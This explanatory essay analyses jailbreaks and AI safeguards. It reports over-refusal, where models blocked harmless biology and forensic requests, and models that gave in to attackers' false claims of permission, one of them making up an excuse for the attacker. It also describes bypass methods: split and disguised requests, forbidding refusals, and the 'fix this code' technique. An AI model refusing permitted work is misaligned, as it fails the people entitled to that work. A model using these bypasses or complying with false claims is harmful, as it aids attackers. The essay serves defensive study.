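The demonstration also exposed a weakness in classifiers that read only the answer. A prompt can dictate an answer's vocabulary as well as its content. If a reader's prompt assigns code names to the characters in *The Salt Ledger*, a classifier that sees only the companion's reply cannot tell that the reply names the culprit. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Such a classifier should also be able to interpret a one-letter answer to a forced choice.

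They tested several versions by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
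| Two stages, the first one cheaper | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

In the final version, a probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the oldest system's. After about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

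The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving in computation. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities occurred independently, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the questions changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

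Getting past a classifier can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An ordinary outline or table avoids most of this loss but leaves the answer readable to the classifier.

Classifiers can also fail when the text is not disguised. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may miss an attack split into a series of innocent-looking questions, as in the experiments by Glukhov and colleagues. And when a user pastes in a restricted text and asks for a summary, it is unclear whether the classifier should block information the user already has.

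### The safety margin and what it costs

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately draws the line for its classifier so that it blocks some requests that are probably fine. Anthropic calls the zone between this line and clearly harmful requests a safety margin. A prompt that gets slightly past the line usually reaches only material in this margin.

Because harmful requests are rare, widening the margin blocks many more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 readers write to the novel companion and 100 of them are trying to extract the ending. With a narrow margin, the publisher's classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the other readers, or 999 people. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 10%, or 9,990 people. For each of the nine additional catches,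 the classifier wrongly blocks about a thousand more people. That many wrongful blocks would be absurd for protecting a novel's ending, but may be reasonable for biological weapons.

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. SC Media reported the company's launch results. In an automated test with mostly simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. These figures don't separate the effect of better classifiers from the effect of blocking more.

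Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The margin mostly covers the low-risk group, which includes scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them. A classifier it added in June 2026 to stop one reported technique also flags harmless coding requests more often.

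Biology shows even more clearly how safeguards can block harmless requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work, but the system passes blocked requests to a less capable model.

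A more accurate classifier can therefore block fewer harmless requests without letting more dangerous ones through. At any given level of accuracy, however, blocking more dangerous requests also means blocking more harmless ones.

### Training on safe completions

OpenAI has applied the idea of judging outputs to model training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, begin with two prompts to o3 for the same technical figures about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. Yuan and colleagues blame training that teaches a model to classify the request and then either comply or refuse.

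Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the response. A safety score s is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a minor one. A helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, gives credit for doing the task or for offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

For a reader who asks the novel companion for the ending, the rewards might look like this, again with invented scores:

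| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full ending | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A strong hint | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A discussion of the last chapter's themes that doesn't name the culprit | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The discussion gets the highest reward, so training favours telling readers as much as possible without revealing the secret. This helps with prompts that specify a level of detail. In biology, for example, a general explanation may be harmless when a full protocol would be dangerous, and a model trained this way can answer more generally than the user asked. Prompts that forbid refusals are also less effective, because the model can respond safely without refusing. But if a prompt restricts the model to a choice among harmful options, it can neither refuse nor give a safe answer unless it ignores the format.

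On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others, with a slight decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. On the biology prompts, it was more helpful than the other model but no safer. GPT-5's better record on biology may therefore be due more to its other improvements. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work with the same aim, but its own method keeps the refusal and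 makes it more constructive.

Most of these prompts came from ordinary traffic, not from people trying to defeat the training. The GPT-5 models that Ye and colleagues attacked also had this training, and they still gave harmful answers 17% to 52% of the time. The reward applies only during training. Once the model is in use, it writes whatever its training and the prompt make likely. A classifier, in contrast, checks each answer as the model writes it.

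### A theorem about long prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no amount of training can make a model safe against every prompt unless the training removes the unwanted behaviour completely.

They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

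P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before any prompt, and safety tuning makes it small. A behaviour score rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt, the bad component's expected score is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two components stay distinguishable. As P₋ writes, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on a logarithmic scale, however long the text already is.

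Then for any small ε there is a prompt after which the expected score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The guaranteed length of this prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof builds the prompt from sentences that the bad component would produce, and these serve as evidence about which component is producing the text. The odds in favour of the bad component start at α to 1 − α, and each sentence multiplies them by about e^β. After enough sentences, the model continues almost exactly as the bad component would.

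The prompt can stay short because its required length grows only with the logarithm of how rare the bad behaviour is. If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Training that made the bad behaviour another thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence. These values fall within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In their experiment, they trained a version of Llama 2 to behave badly, and prompts written by that version made the ordinary chat version behave badly after a few sentences.

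The theorem gives some support to the idea that supplying restricted content, through a long prefill or a harmful draft, makes a model more likely to continue it, but it matches real attacks only loosely. It covers only the next sentence, while a useful harmful answer may need many. An attacker also has no direct access to the bad component and has to imitate it. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but a real model may have no split that meets the second and third conditions. There is also no agreed score for each sentence a real model produces.

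Wolf and colleagues also considered a safeguard that resembles a filter, in which the system generates n answers and shows the user the one with the best behaviour score. The attacker's prompt then needs to be only log(n)/β longer. With the same numbers as before, choosing the best of a thousand answers again adds about 0.7 of a sentence.

Best-of-n selection always shows the user one of the n answers, so if all of them are bad, the user gets a bad one. A safety classifier can withhold every answer. It can also check the prompt, and a prompt made of several sentences of forbidden behaviour is the kind of input it is built to detect. The theorem guarantees that some prompt will change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that such a prompt will also get past a second system.

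Adding a classifier doesn't prove the whole system safe either. If a prompt makes the model produce restricted output with probability c, and the classifier misses that output with probability m, the attack succeeds with probability c × m. Under the theorem's assumptions, an attacker can push c close to 1, but the theorem sets no limit on m, which depends on the classifier and on how the attacker disguises the exchange. Red-teaming can estimate m only for attacks that people have tried.

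## What separates a detailed request from a circumvention?

People in many jobs have good reason to dictate the content of a sensitive answer. A court interpreter may need a threatening letter translated into English with the threats intact. A historian may want a model to quote a propaganda leaflet and explain it, and a novelist may want a poisoner who sounds competent. Content moderators who use a model to classify hateful posts have to show it those posts. OpenAI publishes a model for that job, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* tells moderation teams to put their own written policy in the system message and the post in the user message.

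Security staff have the same problem with attack code. *The story behind the intelligence*, from Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response. Talos calls this a "safety penalty", because attackers can switch to models without such limits.

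### How often models refuse harmless requests

Some over-refusal happens because models react to alarming words. Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2024 to measure this. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used it to test whether the form of the refusals in a model's training data makes the problem worse. They trained four small base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the safety answers were written. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

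| Safety answers in the training data | Compliance with harmless XSTest prompts | Compliance with harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|
| A stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Reasons, then a stock refusal | 60% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% |

With the usual format (first row), the model refused or hedged on about six in ten harmless questions. Kim and Kim think the model learns to connect the stock phrase with surface features of the prompt, such as the word "shoot", rather than with its meaning. Better explanations fixed much of this, but compliance with a second set of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 2% to 5% or 6%, when the training answers gave only reasons or named the act.

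The researchers tuned these models themselves on very little data, so the figures don't show how often a commercial assistant refuses harmless requests. XSTest's harmless prompts only look dangerous, so it also doesn't test the interpreter's problem of whether to translate a letter that contains real threats. A model that understood every word of the letter would still need a rule for that.

### What OpenAI lets a user supply

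OpenAI has such a rule, and has narrowed it over time. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, told models never to refuse to transform or analyse content that the user had supplied. The February 2025 version made an exception. OpenAI intended that version to cover every reason for its models to refuse, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). As *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the rules, they divided disallowed content into categories and banned even transformations in one of them. The version that OpenAI published in October 2025 kept this division:

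| Category | Examples | May the model write it? | May the model rework the user's own text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No | No |
| Restricted | Steps for making weapons, sensitive personal data | No | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | In some contexts, such as medicine or history | Yes, within limits |

Under this rule, if a user uploads an alumni directory, a model should turn it into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers when asked, but it should not look up private numbers itself. The user has to include the text, because with only a title or a link, the model would have to supply the restricted part. OpenAI also treats restricted content as restricted when it is disguised, such as by writing it backwards or in cipher. A good cause, such as research, does not entitle anyone to new restricted material.

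OpenAI argues that the user already has the text and that other tools can translate it or check its spelling. This reasoning works well for information but less well for persuasion. If someone pastes in an extremist leaflet and asks for a translation, the user learns nothing new, but the leaflet can reach more readers. The exception seems to allow this if read literally. OpenAI leaves some misuse to monitoring and other measures outside the model, partly because the model often lacks the context to recognise it.

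OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says these values should help models handle situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and judges them similar in practice. One addition tells models not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Mowshowitz also describes the Spec as a set of rules, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. A rule about supplied text is easier to check, because anyone can compare the answer with the prompt, but character may be more useful in unforeseen cases such as the leaflet.

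Neither approach guarantees what a model will do. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Definitions of an attack

Definitions of a jailbreak differ in what a judge must examine. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* (2026), by the AI consultancy Convective, uses the common definition, which depends only on the result. Wei and colleagues used similar scoring in 2023.

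Microsoft's *Content filter* describes "user prompt attacks" as prompts designed to provoke a model into behaviour it was trained to avoid, or into breaking the rules in its system message. They range from elaborate role-play to "subtle subversion of the safety objective". Because this definition depends on purpose, it includes attempts that fail and excludes prompts that bypass a restriction by accident.

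An older page, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, instead listed methods of attack: changing the system's rules, giving it a new persona, inserting false conversational content or asking for encoded output. One example is a user who wants to talk only in URL encoding, the format web addresses use for special characters. The request has no harmful subject, and a programmer testing a website might well make it.

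The same list shows how much depends on who uses a method. False conversational content would include replies that the assistant never wrote, but OpenAI lets developers send such replies through its API as part of the normal service.

### Five tests and four requests

These rules and definitions suggest five possible tests of whether a prompt is a circumvention:

- The user lies about the purpose or hides it.
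- Part of the prompt has no use except to disable a safeguard.
- The model would refuse the same output if the user asked for it plainly.
- The output gives the user harmful uplift.
- The technique works on many other requests.

Suppose four people use the companion to *The Salt Ledger*, which must not reveal the novel's ending.

- A translator working for a foreign publisher pastes in the last chapter and asks for it in Portuguese.
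- A teacher who is halfway through the book runs a 40-question quiz through the companion. The quiz software accepts only A, B or C, and one question asks who burned the ledger.
- A critic who has finished the book openly tries to make the companion break its rule, by dictating the first words of the answer and forbidding it to decline.
- A blogger who hasn't read the book claims to be its editor and asks for the ending, in order to post it online.

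Most people would probably call the critic's and the blogger's prompts circumventions and the other two ordinary requests. The table shows each test's result for each prompt and marks a result as wrong if it conflicts with this judgement.

| Is it a circumvention? | Translator | Teacher | Critic | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| False or hidden purpose | No | No | No (wrong) | Yes |
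| Part that only disables a safeguard | No | No | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Refusal of the plain request | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful uplift | No | Yes (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Works on many requests | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |

Four invented cases can help us see why each test fails, but they can't show which test is best, since different cases would change the score.

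Testing whether the model would refuse a plain request also classes the translator's request as a circumvention, as the definition by Wei and colleagues would. It is also unclear what counts as the plain request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should give the formula for a sphere. In another, the user wants the same volume to build the bomb, and the model should refuse. The requested output is identical, but the test's result depends on whether the "plain" version includes the purpose.

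The uplift test measures how much the answer helps the user, not how the user got it. The teacher learns the ending by accident. The critic has already read the book, so the answer adds nothing under the leakage formula. The publisher would still want to know about the critic's prompt, because the next person to use it may not have read the book.

How widely a technique works mainly helps a developer judge how urgently to respond, which is why Anthropic looked for universal jailbreaks in its public challenge. It is little help in deciding whether a particular prompt is a circumvention. Asking for a translation of pasted text works for any book and circumvents nothing, while claiming to have edited a novel in order to get its text is a circumvention even though it works only for that novel.

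A better test for prompts that dictate the form of an answer is whether any part of the prompt only disables a safeguard. One way to check is to delete the part and see what the user loses. Without "in Portuguese", the translator doesn't get a translation, and without the three-letter limit, the teacher's software stops working. Deleting the order not to decline only lowers the critic's chance of getting past the rule.

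A developer could also test this by adding the suspicious phrase to a few hundred harmless requests and checking whether the answers improve. But the same words can have different uses. Researchers studying harmless labelling tasks told models that they had to pick a label, and Chen and colleagues used a similar demand to get harmful answers. The test also misses the blogger, whose claim looks like ordinary background information. Anyone who knew the claim was false could say that its only use was to unlock the ending, but that judgement would depend entirely on the lie.

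### When a claim of permission is enough

The blogger's method is common among real attackers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed prompt logs and other files that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. Most of the time, an attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Attackers often succeeded by saying they owned the target equipment, or by describing the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

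In one case, someone with little programming knowledge asked a model for tools to flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network, and the model built them. It began to object as the requests became more suspicious, but the attacker kept insisting that the devices were virtual machines. By then the basic tool was finished, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

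Another user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages. When the user claimed that the recipients were former members of the user's own site, the model completely withdrew its objection. It also made up an excuse, that the names of other companies on the address lists were only internal labels. The user's other statements contradicted this.

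Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes a similar reversal in a suspected ransomware operation. Claude refused to log in to a live production system, so the operator opened a new session and claimed to have authorisation. Claude then went ahead, though the new session may have contributed to the change as well as the claim.

Many of the attackers in these cases lied, which supports the false-claim test, but the cases also show two problems with it. First, one group, which Talos links to a platform called Hephaestus, hid its purpose and avoided refusals by choosing neutral verbs for its instructions. It didn't need to lie, so a safeguard that looked for lies would have missed it. Second, the false claims that worked were the same sentences an honest security tester would write.

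The logs don't show how much the claims helped, because Talos gives no success rates and nobody sent the same requests without the claims for comparison. The logs also come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, who may use simpler methods than other attackers.

A little arithmetic shows why an unverified claim is weak evidence even if it is usually true. By Bayes' rule, a claim changes the odds that a user has permission as follows:

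odds after = odds before × P(claim | permission) / P(claim | no permission)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten people who ask a model to probe a server have permission, so the odds that a requester has permission are 9 to 1. If 60% of permitted users mention their permission and 20% of attackers falsely claim to have it, a claim raises the odds to 27 to 1. Once attackers learn that the claim works, 60% of them may make it too, and the claim would then leave the odds at 9 to 1. A document that 80% of permitted users and 2% of attackers could produce would raise the odds to 360 to 1.

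Checking permission outside the conversation therefore helps much more than training the model to be suspicious. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an example from August 2026: two access tiers for approved defenders who work on explicitly authorised projects. According to Convective, one model in the Talos logs tried to check permission within the conversation. It responded with a request for the web address of the bug bounty programme or a written description of what the tester was allowed to do. A model can't easily tell whether such a document is genuine.

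Under OpenAI's written rules, if a user admits to a criminal purpose, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give, but a good purpose does not unlock restricted content. If the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume the best, and it should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. An attacker who follows these rules closely will say nothing about the purpose, which is roughly what the Hephaestus group did.

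For some requests, OpenAI avoids the problem of false claims by having the model give an answer that doesn't depend on who the user says they are. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is leaning towards a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give general arguments for the other candidate, but not tailor them to his age or family. Otherwise, OpenAI points out, people could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. This guards against that misuse without accusing anyone of lying, but a father who is telling the truth gets a less useful answer.

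### Judging by intent, method or output

The best argument for judging by intent is that it treats people fairly. The teacher and the blogger both get the ending, but only the blogger set out to break a rule, and suspending the teacher's account would be absurd. However, as OpenAI admits, a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. A company reviewing an account can look at months of activity, so it can judge intent better than a model answering one prompt.

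A request can be judged by its method before the model has produced anything, because the method is visible in the prompt. The method can also be evidence of intent, since someone who forbids a refusal evidently expects one. A developer who studies methods can fix the weakness the critic found before the blogger hears of it. But a list of forbidden methods will flag the programmer who wants URL encoding and miss most of the attackers in the Talos logs, who hardly used a method.

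Judging a request by its output avoids guessing the user's intent, and it still works when an attacker rewords the prompt. It is also closest to what developers are trying to prevent, since a dangerous recipe is equally dangerous however the user asked for it. Its main weakness is that whether a text is harmful can depend on who receives it. OpenAI's rule on supplied text deals with part of this by having the model compare its output with what the user put in, which requires no other knowledge of the user.

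These arguments are mostly compatible because they suit different decisions. Comparing the output with what the user supplied is the best way to decide whether to answer. The method is most useful for deciding what to repair, and the intent for deciding whether to penalise someone. For the novel, this means the translator gets the chapter and the quiz software gets a way to record a refusal. The publisher repairs the weakness that the critic found without punishing the critic, and it may suspend the blogger if it can show that the claim was false.

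Requests spread over time are harder to classify. Talos found attackers who divided risky work among several sessions and files so that each piece looked harmless. A patient reader could do the same with the companion, asking on different days who had a key to the office, who owned matches and who left the party early. No single answer would reveal the ending, and no prompt would contain a lie or an instruction to disable anything. To notice the pattern, the publisher would have to keep the conversations and examine them together, including those of readers who simply like talking about the book.

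## Was a plain request to fix code a jailbreak?

In June 2026, a dispute over whether a prompt counted as a jailbreak led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for every customer. The prompt asked the model to fix some code, and it made no false claim and did not forbid a refusal.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so only a small number of partners in its defensive cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, received it. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stricter safety classifiers.

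Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to provide information it was supposed to withhold about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run the tests.

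On Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning of a national security concern. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never used export controls to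 halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

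The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

### What Amazon's researchers asked for

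Most of what the public knows about the researchers' report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes the test. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code that they had planted flaws in. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older line of Claude models, to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. Then they asked the models to "fix this code". They took several more steps, partly by hand, to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

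The first request mentions a sensitive activity, looking for security flaws, while the second mentions only the working code the user wants. The model has to do much of the same work for both, because it cannot repair a flaw without finding it. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to find flaws. The attacker would only need to check which lines of the original file had changed.

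A test script can reveal more about a flaw than a patch does. The script usually checks that the flaw is gone by trying to trigger it, so running it on the unrepaired program may amount to a small attack. This could explain why the two published accounts differ. Moussouris writes of scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

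"Fix this code" is a transformation request, but the corrections give the user information they didn't have, as when a reader asks the companion to correct a guess at the ending of *The Salt Ledger*. Amazon's researchers learned little about the code from the patches because they had planted some of the flaws and could look up the others. Someone with an unfamiliar program could learn much more.

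The evidence that the wording made the difference is thin. The public accounts give no success rates and don't say how often the researchers tried each request. Fable 5 also accepted at least one request that named the sensitive activity. Maynard, in *How I Fixed Five API Vulnerabilities with One Prompt*, describes asking it to run a security check on a small web service and fix any vulnerabilities, and getting five fixes. (Anthropic changed its classifiers in June, so the two cases may have involved different safeguards.)

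### Three accounts of what it meant

Moussouris says the technique didn't bypass any guardrail. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers helping with this the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She thinks the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, so no developer could block them without making the model worse at repairing software. She accepts that attackers look for the same flaws, but says they can use other models, including foreign and open-weight ones that US export controls don't cover. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a similar case. Willison, a software developer, agrees with her and calls security flaws the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

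Her argument is strongest for the patches and weaker for the exploit demonstration, which she doesn't discuss separately. A defender may well need such a demonstration, though, to confirm that a flaw is real.

The government held that this was a jailbreak, that a highly credible partner had reported it, and that Anthropic should have fixed it at once. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company.

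The government's concern makes more sense given that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using Mythos-level skills. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they fell short of Mythos. If three ordinary words get past the safeguards on easy flaws, they might also work on flaws that only Mythos can find. A test on catalogued and planted flaws can't rule this out, even if weaker models find those flaws too.

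In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to test whether this technique gives attackers an advantage. It would use real, unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the code with Fable 5 and the technique, while others would try with the two weaker models. If the first group does no better, the technique gives attackers nothing extra on the kind of task that worried the government.

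Anthropic's position is between the other two. It accepts that the technique bypassed a safeguard, but considers the bypass minor because it reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the open letter also said that several of them could do this kind of review.

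In early July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Parts of the Amazon test fall into different categories on this list:

| What the user gets | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to simple or already identified flaws | Benign | Allow |
| Flaws that other models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
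| Flaws that other widely available models cannot find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| A newly developed exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |

Most of what the test produced belongs in the first two rows, which supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. The exploit demonstration appears to belong in the last row, even though Haiku 4.5 could write the same code. The list sorts exploits by the activity involved, while Anthropic's defence relies on a comparison with other models. Anthropic also published the list after the dispute, so it doesn't show where the company would have drawn these lines beforehand.

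### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says stops the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

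The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for repaired code. Ye and colleagues found that rewording an attack can change its success rate sixfold. In July, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a broader test to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but an attacker could break those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

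The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that it did. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos, so they have to use whatever the classifier lets through.

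Anthropic's own tests suggest that the new classifier did little about the flaws in the report. Opus 4.8 could find all of them and reproduce the exploit, so an attacker whose blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 may get the same answer. The classifier protects against harder flaws if the technique works on those, but nobody had publicly shown that it does. Either way, honest programmers whose requests are blocked also get a weaker model.

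### Grading a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic drew the lesson that developers and governments need a shared way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) notes that the planned standard focuses on a jailbreak's outcomes and impact, not simply on whether one is possible. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in early July published a first version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

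- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up such experts.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
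- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential gets zero.

The sum of the four scores sets the provisional level. Assessors can raise this level but can't lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix the problem soon. If the capability gain score is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

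Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack rates CJS-0.

Another set of examples uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produces the same output rates CJS-0. Similarly, revealing the ending of *The Salt Ledger* is a serious leak the week before publication, but not to a reader who has already seen it in a dozen reviews.

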